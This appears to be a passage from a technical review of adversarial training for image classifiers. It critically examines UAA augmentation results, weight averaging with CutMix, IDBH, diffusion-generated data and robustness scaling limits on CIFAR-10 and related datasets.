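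UAA is an augmentation only in how training uses it, since its perturbations come from attacking classifiers. Good results for UAA would therefore show that useful perturbations can be generated earlier and with less computation, not that flips, erased squares and blended images can replace adversarial perturbations.

### What it adds to ordinary augmentations

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-34-10 with and without UAA. The networks without UAA were trained with soft labels, which account for much of their accuracy under attack. In the first row, the network without UAA used soft labels and no added augmentation, and the paper gives no PGD result for it.

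| Other augmentations | Clean, without UAA | Clean, with UAA | FGSM, without | FGSM, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.42% | 89.37% | 16.67% | 39.93% | – | 25.06% |
| RandomErasing | 92.38% | 91.17% | 41.56% | 44.76% | 19.18% | 27.51% |
| RandAugment | 92.40% | 91.36% | 43.48% | 46.93% | 22.11% | 33.61% |
| RandomErasing + AugMix | 92.61% | 92.29% | 46.93% | 54.62% | 33.58% | 51.17% |
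| RandAugment + AugMix | 92.86% | 92.32% | 47.16% | 49.55% | 30.52% | 47.44% |

UAA raised accuracy under FGSM, FGSM with a random start, and PGD in every comparable pair of rows. The gains under PGD ranged from 8 to 18 points. Clean accuracy fell by about two points when UAA was used without other augmentations, and by 0.3 to 1.2 points when it was used with them.

Wang and colleagues also tested UAA on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and report that UAA combined with other augmentations was more robust than every competing augmentation in their comparison. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under PGD was 30.46%, compared with 17.21% for Hmix, the best of the others. However, the same UAA network had an accuracy of only 19.50% under FGSM, a weaker attack, so the 30.46% is not a trustworthy measure of robustness.

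They attribute the CIFAR-10 results to synergy between diverse augmentations. The ordinary augmentations showed no synergy under FGSM, since their joint gain was smaller than the sum of their separate gains. We can make the same comparison for UAA and AugMix, starting from either RandomErasing or RandAugment. All gains below are in percentage points.

| Starting from | Attack | UAA adds | AugMix adds | Both add | Joint gain minus sum |
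|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomErasing | PGD | 8.33 | 14.40 | 31.99 | +9.26 |
| RandAugment | PGD | 11.50 | 8.41 | 25.33 | +5.42 |
| RandomErasing | FGSM | 3.20 | 5.37 | 13.06 | +4.49 |
| RandAugment | FGSM | 3.45 | 3.68 | 6.07 | −1.06 |
| RandomErasing | FGSM, random start | 3.72 | 6.76 | 14.37 | +3.89 |
| RandAugment | FGSM, random start | 3.47 | 3.14 | 7.02 | +0.41 |

Under PGD, from both starting points, UAA and AugMix together improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, so the figures show synergy between them. The synergy also appears when accuracy is compared as odds instead of percentages. Starting from RandomErasing, UAA alone multiplies the odds of a correct answer under PGD by 1.6, and AugMix alone by 2.1. Together they multiply the odds by 4.4, more than the 3.4 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

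The synergy is less certain than it looks in the table, because Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated runs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports standard deviations of up to 1.7 points under attack when adversarial training is combined with AugMix or RandAugment. The difference in the last column of the table depends on four accuracies, so errors of that size would give it a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Chance could then plausibly explain a surplus of 5.42 points, but would be unlikely to explain one of 9.26.

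There is no such synergy between UAA and a single ordinary augmentation. Compared with soft labels alone, UAA adds 23.26 points under FGSM and RandomErasing adds 24.89, but together they add only 28.09. RandAugment gives much the same picture. The missing PGD figure prevents the same calculation for PGD, but UAA and RandomErasing could show synergy there only if the network with soft labels alone had more than 16.73% accuracy. It had 16.67% under FGSM, and PGD should be the stronger attack. (This assumes that the network trained with UAA alone had soft labels too.)

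So the benefits of UAA and RandomErasing mostly overlap, but adding AugMix roughly doubles UAA's benefit to a network that already has RandomErasing. Perhaps the generator produces more varied perturbations when AugMix gives it more varied images. AugMix might also smooth the loss in a way that hinders PGD, and these tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues argue that many augmentations don't combine, and they present UAA as a way around this. They say it is hard to apply MixUp or CutMix after RandAugment because RandAugment may rotate or shift the image. This seems exaggerated, since two rotated images of the same size can still be blended, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues combined both mixing methods with random rotations. UAA's perturbation is easy to add to other augmentations because it doesn't move objects in the image, but other augmentations can be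 combined without it.

### Generator budget and architecture

Wang and colleagues also tested the combination of UAA, RandomErasing and AugMix, varying the size of the perturbations that UAA adds during training.

| Generator budget ε | In colour levels | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 93.76% | 56.81% | 37.45% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% |
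| 0.05 | 12.8 | 90.84% | 54.47% | 41.95% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 64.79% | 22.32% | 17.50% |

The trade-off they describe between accuracy and robustness appears only in the first step, from 0.01 to 0.03, which lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises accuracy under PGD by 11 points. Beyond 0.03, the network does worse in every column. The smallest budget gives the highest accuracy under FGSM but much lower accuracy under PGD, so anyone who tuned UAA with FGSM alone would choose the wrong budget.

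The results also depend on the architecture of the final model.

| Network | Clean, without UAA | Clean, with UAA | FGSM, without | FGSM, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 91.13% | 92.29% | 4.60% | 54.62% | 0.43% | 48.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.53% | 92.18% | 8.94% | 54.13% | 1.15% | 49.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.50% | 90.44% | 26.52% | 52.68% | 20.93% | 53.69% |
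| WaveCNet | 87.55% | 92.12% | 10.03% | 33.00% | 7.26% | 13.08% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that UAA raises the WideResNet's accuracy under PGD from 0.43% to 48.83%, but the higher figure appears to be for UAA combined with RandomErasing and AugMix, since the clean and FGSM figures in the same table row match those for the combination. UAA without the other two reached 25.06%. RandomErasing and AugMix without UAA reached 33.58%, so soft labels and ordinary augmentations account for about 33 of the 48 points gained.

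WaveCNet, which uses wavelet transforms to make a network less sensitive to noise, gained less than 6 points under PGD from UAA training. That is a poor result for an augmenter that Wang and colleagues call model-agnostic, although the training also raised WaveCNet's clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

The result for the ResNet-18 without UAA also looks wrong. It kept 20.93% accuracy under PGD, but ordinary training should leave a network with almost none at the usual budget, as it did for the WideResNet and the ResNet-50. A weak attack could explain the difference, and so could soft labels if its training used them.

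### Time saved compared with adversarial training

The direct comparison with PGD-AT used the same WideResNet-34-10 and one Nvidia 4090 graphics card.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | Time | Share of PGD-AT's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% | 10 h 43 min | 100% |
| UAA + RandomErasing + AugMix | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 6 h 59 min | 65% |
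| UAA + RandAugment | 91.36% | 46.93% | 33.61% | 2 h 2 min | 19% |

Wang and colleagues describe the slower UAA combination as comparable in robustness to PGD-AT. Its robustness is 6 points higher under FGSM but 19 points lower under PGD, which is normally the more informative attack. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, because Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not as a strong test.

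The lead of nearly 14 points in clean accuracy is partly due to a weak baseline. Fu and colleagues' PGD-AT network had the same architecture and reached 86.83%, 8 points more than the one here. Compared with that network, UAA's lead would have been 5.5 points. Ordinary training also did worse than usual in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their plain WideResNet reached 91.13%, while Athalye and colleagues trained a wide ResNet to 95% on the same images. Both comparisons suggest that the network could have reached higher accuracy with a better training recipe.

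It is unclear from the timing table whether the hours for UAA include training the generator, but the comparison probably holds either way. Suppose PGD-AT ran for 100 epochs with eleven pairs of passes per update, or about 35 seconds per epoch for each pair. If training the generator took the equivalent of three pairs for ten epochs, it would add less than 20 minutes. The shares of PGD-AT's time would rise from 65% to 68% and from 19% to 22%. Anyone using the same generator for several models would need to train it only once.

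AugMix has a larger effect on training time. The slower combination took almost five hours longer than the faster one, although both use the generator and RandomErasing takes hardly any time. AugMix usually passes three versions of each image through the network and penalises differences between the outputs, which could account for most of the gap.

RandomErasing and AugMix without UAA kept 33.58% accuracy under PGD, practically the same as the 33.61% for UAA with RandAugment. If AugMix is as slow without UAA as with it, UAA with RandAugment reaches that accuracy in under a third of the time. The time saved over PGD-AT is harder to judge because the accuracies differ so much.

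PGD-AT is also a slow baseline. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 benchmark, the single-step methods FGSM-RS-CS and LIET took 26% and 37% of PGD-AT's time and lost less than two points of accuracy under AutoAttack. That benchmark used a smaller network, so its percentages can't be compared directly with UAA's 19% and 65%. To show an advantage over single-step methods, UAA would have to beat one on the same machine, but Wang and colleagues' timing table doesn't include any.

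### Accuracies that don't fit together

PGD-AT's 68.00% accuracy under PGD is the most important figure to question, because the paper uses it as the baseline for UAA. The same network scored only 48.95% under FGSM, which is a weaker attack. When a stronger attack does far less damage than a weaker one, it is a standard sign that the test is faulty.

Wang and colleagues expected PGD-AT to do well here because it was trained with the same ten-step attack used in the test. Carlini and colleagues do warn that testing with the training attack can overstate robustness, but this doesn't explain why FGSM did more damage than PGD. PGD-AT trains on perturbations from throughout the budget, and other networks trained this way show the usual pattern of PGD doing more damage. Fu and colleagues' network kept 56.88% under FGSM and 52.32% under ten-step PGD. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the averaged PGD-AT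 network kept 55.05% under ten-step PGD, also far below 68%.

FGSM reduced the two WideResNets' clean accuracy by similar amounts, 29.6 points for Wang and colleagues' network and 30.0 for Fu and colleagues', as one would expect if both tests used a budget of 8/255. Ten-step PGD reduced it by only 10.5 points for Wang and colleagues' network, compared with 34.5 for Fu and colleagues'. This suggests that Wang and colleagues ran FGSM at full strength but that their PGD attack was too weak, perhaps because its budget was smaller or its steps were too short to reach the edge of the budget. If accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the size of the change, their PGD attack was moving colour values by about 2.4 levels instead of 8.

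The paper's description of its attacks doesn't give their budget. Wang and colleagues set the generator's budget to 0.03 during training, but the attacker's budget in the test may differ.

Some of the paper's other results also show higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, the reverse of the expected order. On CIFAR-100 this happened even with the undefended network, so the cause there is probably the attack and not UAA. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 with UAA showed a much smaller reversal, with 53.69% accuracy under PGD and 52.68% under FGSM.

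A second contradiction is in the best UAA combination's accuracy under PGD, which is 51.17% in the comparison of augmentations but 48.83% in the comparison with PGD-AT and in the tests of budgets and architectures. The clean and FGSM accuracies are identical to two decimals, so the results almost certainly come from the same trained weights. The two PGD figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them is probably the error rate, recorded as accuracy by mistake.

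The mix-up is easy to miss near 50%. If the lower figure is right, the synergy between UAA and AugMix, starting from RandomErasing, would shrink by only 2.34 points, from 9.26 to 6.92. The mix-up is more worrying for what it suggests about how the paper's tables were compiled. If the same thing happened to PGD-AT's 68.00%, its real accuracy would be 32.00%. That would put the two attacks in the right order, but it would be oddly low for PGD-AT and would make UAA the more robust method under PGD.

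A weak PGD attack is the likelier explanation. In these tests, PGD reduced accuracy from its clean level by 10.5 points for PGD-AT and by 43.5 points, about four times as much, for UAA with RandomErasing and AugMix. If both networks were tested with the same weak attack, a full-strength attack would lower UAA's accuracy at 8/255 well below 48.83% and leave it further behind PGD-AT than the table suggests.

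### Whether the remaining robustness is real

The attacks on CIFAR-10 offer some evidence in UAA's favour. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM in every WideResNet result with UAA, as expected. Starting FGSM from a random point mostly didn't help the attack. At the chosen generator budget of 0.03, the WideResNets trained with UAA were 0.7 to 2.7 points more accurate with the random start than under plain FGSM. Against the network trained with a generator budget of 0.1, the random start did help, lowering accuracy by a further 1.7 points.

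Those checks are too weak to rule out gradient masking. A random start seldom helps against the flat regions that soft labels can create. Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network kept 64.01% accuracy under ten-step PGD, more than UAA's best combination, yet it had almost no real robustness. UAA's networks may be more robust than that network because they had extra training on perturbed images, but ten-step PGD can't show how much more.

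Wang and colleagues also used C&W, another gradient-based attack, and Pixel, a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Pixel changes very few pixels by any amount, whereas an ℓ∞ attack changes all of them slightly. Resisting Pixel therefore gives little information about robustness at 8/255. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, searches within the ℓ∞ budget.

A simple first check would be to run the attacks for more steps. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. Running PGD at several budgets would also show whether the original test used a budget of fewer than 8 levels.

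Results on transferred attacks need more careful interpretation for UAA than for soft labels. The UAA generator learns to fool classifiers other than the final model, so the final model trains on transferred perturbations. It could therefore do well against transferred attacks and still fail against a white-box attacker, as Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained networks did.

The best next test would be to run AutoAttack on PGD-AT and the UAA networks under the same settings. Wang and colleagues state that their code is in the supplementary materials, so others should be able to run it. Fu and colleagues' PGD-AT network kept 49% accuracy under the strongest of their attacks. To match PGD-AT, the slower UAA combination would have to stay close to 49% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy is already no higher than that under ten-step PGD, a much easier attack.

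## Augmentation and generated images inside adversarial training

None of the substitutes for adversarial training described so far has matched its robustness in a strong test. Augmentation works better as a supplement to adversarial training, where more varied images narrow the gap between the network's robustness on training images and on test images. On CIFAR-10, CutMix adds about three points of robust accuracy when training also uses weight averaging. Tens of millions of generated images, combined with much longer training, add more than ten points. Both methods keep the attack steps, so each training step takes as much computation as before.

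### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained networks get worse on test images when they train for too long, which ordinary networks seldom do. This effect is called robust overfitting. They ran PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 epochs. Accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the cut and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept going down. Robust overfitting also lowered accuracy under attack by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255.

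Robust overfitting develops more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training and leaves much of the robustness in place. It also affects PGD-AT. Neither lowering the learning rate more gradually nor using a larger network prevented it, although larger networks reached higher peak robustness.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-back images. With 1,000 training images held back, a PreActResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% when Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the checkpoint. Early stopping can also save time, since the later epochs only lower robust accuracy. It also accounts for the reported lead of TRADES over plain PGD-AT. With the same network and 20-step PGD attack, PGD-AT with early stopping reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported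 in the TRADES paper.

Because augmentation usually reduces overfitting, Rice and colleagues next added Cutout or MixUp to PGD-AT and tuned the strength of each. They also tried 500,000 extra photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracies under PGD, converted from their error rates.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3% | 53.1% |
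| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra photographs | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Cutout and MixUp slowed the decline in robust accuracy but barely raised its peak. At low strength they didn't stop the overfitting, and at high strength they made the task so hard that the network did worse overall. Only the extra photographs raised the peak by much, though robust accuracy then swung by several points from one epoch to the next. For a while, researchers concluded that adversarial training needs more data and that augmentation beyond cropping can't supply it.

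### Weight averaging and CutMix

Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation does help if one evaluates a running average of the weights. After every update, the program mixes the new weights θ into the average θ′:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ at 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs at the paper's batch size. The table shows the paper's results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, all with early stopping. The attack combined two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with MultiTargeted. The paper doesn't directly list the result for CutMix without averaging, but it follows from another comparison in the paper.

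| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | +7.47 |
| Random cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | +0.78 |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | +4.97 |

Compared with cropping alone, averaging adds 0.78 points and CutMix subtracts 1.13, but together they add 3.84, which is 4.19 points more than the sum of their separate effects. UAA and AugMix also showed synergy, but only under a PGD attack that was probably too weak. The synergy between averaging and CutMix was measured with a much stronger test.

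Rebuffi and colleagues explain why weight averaging works better with CutMix than with cropping alone by comparing it to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With cropping alone, robust overfitting makes the later checkpoints worse, so averaging over a long stretch of training includes weak models. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate drops, so the average can include many good checkpoints.

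Those checkpoints also fail on different images. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three from one training run, all with about the same robust accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 images, each failed on an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging the predictions of many checkpoints would require running them all on every image. Averaging their weights gives nearly the same result with a single network, provided the network's output changes almost linearly between checkpoints, which tends to be true after adversarial training.

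The best value of τ supports this explanation. With cropping alone, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, which averages over only about 130 updates, and longer averages lowered it. With CutMix, longer averages always raised robust accuracy.

However, averaging doesn't always help most where there is least overfitting. Its largest gain in the table is for the network without any augmentation, which should overfit the most. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging added six points to PGD-AT with only crops and flips. Averaging can apparently also make up for a poor training run, which is a different benefit from combining good checkpoints.

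The synergy also depends on the training setup. Li and Spratling (2023) tested the same combination on a PreActResNet-18 under AutoAttack in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*. Averaging alone added 0.97 points, CutMix alone 1.52 and the two together 2.36, slightly less than the sum. Their network was smaller than the one Rebuffi and colleagues used, and they trained it with PGD-AT instead of TRADES. CutMix therefore seems to help reliably when combined with averaging, but it doesn't always need averaging to help.

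With weight averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy on every network that Rebuffi and colleagues tried, by 1.76 points on a ResNet-18 and by 2.90 to 3.56 points on the WideResNets. Clean accuracy rose by one to two points on the WideResNets but fell from 83.12% to 80.57% on the ResNet-18. The best model, a WideResNet-70-16, reached 60.07% robust accuracy and 87.25% clean accuracy.

The WideResNet-28-10 with CutMix (57.50%) slightly outperformed the WideResNet-70-16 with cropping alone (57.17%), although the larger network has more than seven times as many weights. CutMix and averaging add almost nothing to the time per update, so augmentation here saved a great deal of computation in training and at every later prediction, without removing any attack steps.

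The gains were smaller on other datasets. CutMix added 2 points on Tiny-ImageNet but only half a point on SVHN, whose images often contain several digits. On CIFAR-100, the best network reached 32.43% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, up from 30.03% for the best earlier model without extra data.

### Why MixUp helps less

MixUp with averaging beat cropping by only 0.91 points. MixUp draws its mixing weight λ from a distribution controlled by one parameter, α. When α is small, nearly every blend is almost entirely one image, while a large α produces many blends close to half and half. Robust accuracy with averaging was highest at α = 0.2, where images stay close to the originals, and fell as α increased.

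Cutout and CutMix were both most effective with patches about 20 pixels wide, which cover up to 39% of a CIFAR-10 image, so a large change to an image isn't harmful in itself. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the network needs intact fine detail. A pasted patch alters that detail only along its edges, whereas a half-and-half blend of two images alters it everywhere. They also found that two RandAugment operations, Posterize and Invert, are harmful in adversarial training, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Posterize reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, and Invert turns it into a negative.

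Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that CutMix made networks less robust when used without adversarial training, so the pasted patches seem to offer no protection by themselves. In adversarial training, they help the robustness learned on training images carry over to test images.

### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling wanted to know which properties of an augmentation reduce robust overfitting. They define its hardness with an adversarially trained model M that has seen no augmented images:

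$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

Their model had 46.93% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Rotating the test images by 15 degrees lowered that to about 30%, which gives a hardness of about 1.56.

They then trained networks with a dozen augmentations at up to seven levels of hardness. At the lowest levels, a few augmentations raised both clean and robust accuracy. At higher levels, clean accuracy began to fall, but robust accuracy still rose because the network overfitted less. Beyond some point both fell, even though overfitting continued to shrink. A network with little capacity reaches that point at a lower level of hardness. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for a narrow WideResNet-34-1 and 20 pixels wide for a PreActResNet-18.

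Increasing diversity had no such drawback. Li and Spratling did this by using more types of augmentation, varying the position of the change, and varying its strength around the same average. The first two improved both clean and robust accuracy. Varying the strength mostly improved clean accuracy, and improved robust accuracy for only some augmentations.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports a similar result for a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. When RandAugment's operations were tested one at a time, only changes in contrast improved robustness. Three operations clearly reduced it, but including them in RandAugment's random mixture still helped.

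Li and Spratling used these findings to design IDBH, which stands for "improved diversity and balanced hardness". It applies up to four changes in a row:

1. A horizontal flip.
2. Cropshift, which cuts a chosen number of rows and columns from the edges and moves what is left to a random place in the frame.
3. A random change of colour or shape.
4. Random erasing of a rectangle.

The table shows their results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. IDBH has a weak and a strong version, and the table reports the strong one.

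| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training | AutoAttack, best, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 82.50% | 48.21% | 42.46% | 49.18% |
| Cutout | 83.35% | 49.18% | 47.75% | 50.18% |
| CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73% | 48.09% | 50.57% |
| AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15% | 48.71% | 49.53% |
| IDBH | 83.96% | 50.74% | 49.99% | 51.49% |

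Without averaging, IDBH added 2.5 points of robust accuracy and 1.5 of clean accuracy. The network trained with IDBH was more robust at the end of training than the network trained with flips and crops was at its peak. Cutout and CutMix also helped by 1 to 1.5 points, so the earlier finding that they are useless doesn't hold for every training recipe. Li and Spratling chose the best checkpoints using PGD-10 on the test images, which slightly inflates the results of all the methods.

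On a WideResNet-34-10, IDBH raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.42% to 55.83%. The weak version with averaging reached 57.70%. Adding adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network against small harmful changes to its weights, raised this to 58.16%. On SVHN, IDBH raised peak accuracy from 47.48% to 54.56%, but the baseline used no augmentation, so simpler augmentation would probably have produced some of the gain.

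*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) uses IDBH in a different training recipe and reports identical results for the best and final checkpoints, which suggests that the right recipe can eliminate robust overfitting.

AutoAugment is another case where PGD gives misleading results. Tack and others had reported that AutoAugment eliminates robust overfitting and greatly improves robustness. Li and Spratling saw the same improvement under PGD late in training, but under AutoAttack the final network was only half a point better than the baseline's best checkpoint. On the narrow WideResNet it was worse than the baseline, and using PGD to choose the most robust checkpoint gave the wrong one.

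Augmenting an image takes little time, but finding the right settings takes many adversarial training runs. Li and Spratling searched only a small grid because they lacked the compute for an automated search like AutoAugment's. *AROID* (2023) learns the settings during training instead. A second network chooses augmentations for each image and is trained to make them varied and suitably hard for the current model.

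DAJAT, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), trains on one simply augmented copy of each image and several heavily augmented ones, so the network learns from varied images but still learns to classify ordinary ones. It attacks each copy separately, using only two steps per copy. One simple and two heavily augmented copies would need six attack steps per image, compared with ten in the usual PGD-AT.

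### Generated images

Augmentation can only alter existing training images. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images in a series of small steps, can generate as many new ones as needed. If the diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, the classifier still gets no outside data.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, asked whether better generated images lead to more robust classifiers. They replaced DDPM, the diffusion model used in earlier work, with the newer EDM, which has a lower FID (1.97 against 3.17). A lower FID means that the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones. EDM can also generate an image for a requested class, which supplies the label.

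The table gives their comparison for a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three rows are earlier models by Gowal and colleagues (2020), Rebuffi and colleagues, and Gowal and colleagues (2021).

| Source of generated images | Number of images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| DDPM | 1 million | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
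| DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| EDM | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| EDM | 5 million | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

In experiments by Wang, Pang and colleagues, generated images improved both clean and robust accuracy, which adversarial training alone rarely does. The images also stopped robust overfitting, which made much longer training worthwhile. Following earlier work, the researchers did not use CutMix.

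In these experiments, an epoch always contains 50,000 images, however many are generated. With a million generated images, for example, each epoch uses 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated ones. An epoch therefore takes no longer than one on the original images alone, but the best model trained for 2,000 epochs. That is 100 million training examples, each with its own ten-step attack, or 20 times as many as in 100 epochs on the original images. The table doesn't show how much the extra images and the extra epochs each contributed, because both increase together.

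Better generated images can also reduce the amount of training needed. A WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a million images from EDM, the newer generator, reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as the 63.38% from 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images. Clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher with the EDM images. Five repeated EDM runs had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

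Those savings don't include the compute needed to generate the images. EDM takes about 20 diffusion steps per image, so generating 50 million images takes about a billion steps. Like a trained UAA generator, the images can be reused to train many later models, which spreads that compute across them.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found that the quality of generated images affects robust accuracy. It sorted six million DDPM images into ten groups by how closely they resembled real images, then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4% between the most and least realistic groups.

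### A ceiling near 90%

If more images and longer training keep helping, one might expect enough computation to solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this could go. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. Then they fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

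$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa}$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters, apart from FID, are constants found by fitting. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The third term does not depend on the size of the network or the dataset. Only better images reduce it, to a minimum of E when FID is zero. The formula also predicted the results for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

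A related analysis estimated how best to divide additional computation between a larger network and more images. With one of the better generators, the ideal network size grows as computation to the power 0.56, and the ideal number of images as computation to the power 0.43. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about 3.6 times as large and the number of images about 2.7 times as high. With a poor generator, more images help less, and more of the computation should go into the network.

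Earlier record-holding models used more computation than their robustness required. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robustness with 20% less computation in training and 70% less per prediction. The model from their largest run, which used 300 million generated images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. For about a tenth of the attacked images, the original label no longer fits what people see. In one example, people disagreed that a perturbed image of a horse still showed a horse.

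This complicates Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10's classes lie too far apart for an attacker to turn one real image into another, because an attack can apparently still make a 32 × 32 pixel image ambiguous. A classifier that kept the original label for every such image would score 100% but disagree with people on some of them.

The 90% ceiling is less certain than the record. By their estimate, reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their largest run, so a small error in the fitted curve could move its end point by several percentage points. The human study was also small. The figure is more believable because two independent estimates agree on it, but it applies only to CIFAR-10 at this budget and to the kind of methods they tested.

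### Do images close to the test set inflate the scores?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that generated images give models an unfair advantage. Comparing images by the features a network extracts, they found that large generated datasets resemble the test images much more closely than the original training set does. Robustness also improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that models in effect train on near-duplicates of test images, and that RobustBench may overstate their robustness elsewhere.

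The experiment with the closest 1% shows that a small share of the images provides most of the benefit on this test set. This selection can't be used to save computation, because picking those images requires the test set. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the scores are inflated. Many millions of images drawn from a good model of CIFAR-10 will include some that resemble any given test image, even one not yet collected. If the generator covers the whole range of such pictures evenly, the robustness should carry over to new ones, and more data helps because it supplies images similar to those in the test set.

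The advantage would be unfair if the generated images were closer to the standard test set than to new photographs of the same kind. Testing the leading models on a newly collected set would check this directly. If their robust accuracy fell much more than that of models trained without generated images, the result would support Pan, Tang and colleagues. Until such a test is done, it is safer to compare models that use generated images with each other than with models that don't.

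### The current leaders and their computing bill

In Bunzel's 2026 collection of RobustBench models, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. It has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 74% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model. All 98 models in the ranking date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show any later progress.

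The most robust models also lose much less clean accuracy. The top ten on CIFAR-10 average 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. For the WideResNet-70-16, generated images and longer training raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 93.25%. Bunzel's estimate for the same network after ordinary training is 95.34%, so the loss fell from about ten points to two. The real loss is probably larger, since an ordinarily trained network might also gain accuracy from the generated images.

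Adversarial training with generated images can take a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run took more than 10²¹ operations. They equate 10³⁰ operations with about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards, and at that rate 10²¹ would keep one card busy for 27 days at full speed. Actual training runs are slower. They also estimate that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is a little less than expected from eleven pairs of passes, perhaps because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. Without the attacks, the same run would take one card about three days at full speed.

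The extra computation also improves robustness less on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Pang and colleagues' best model reached 42.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with 50 million generated images, 8 points above the previous best but far below the CIFAR-10 results. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 31.30% with a generator trained on the full ImageNet, but that brings in outside data.

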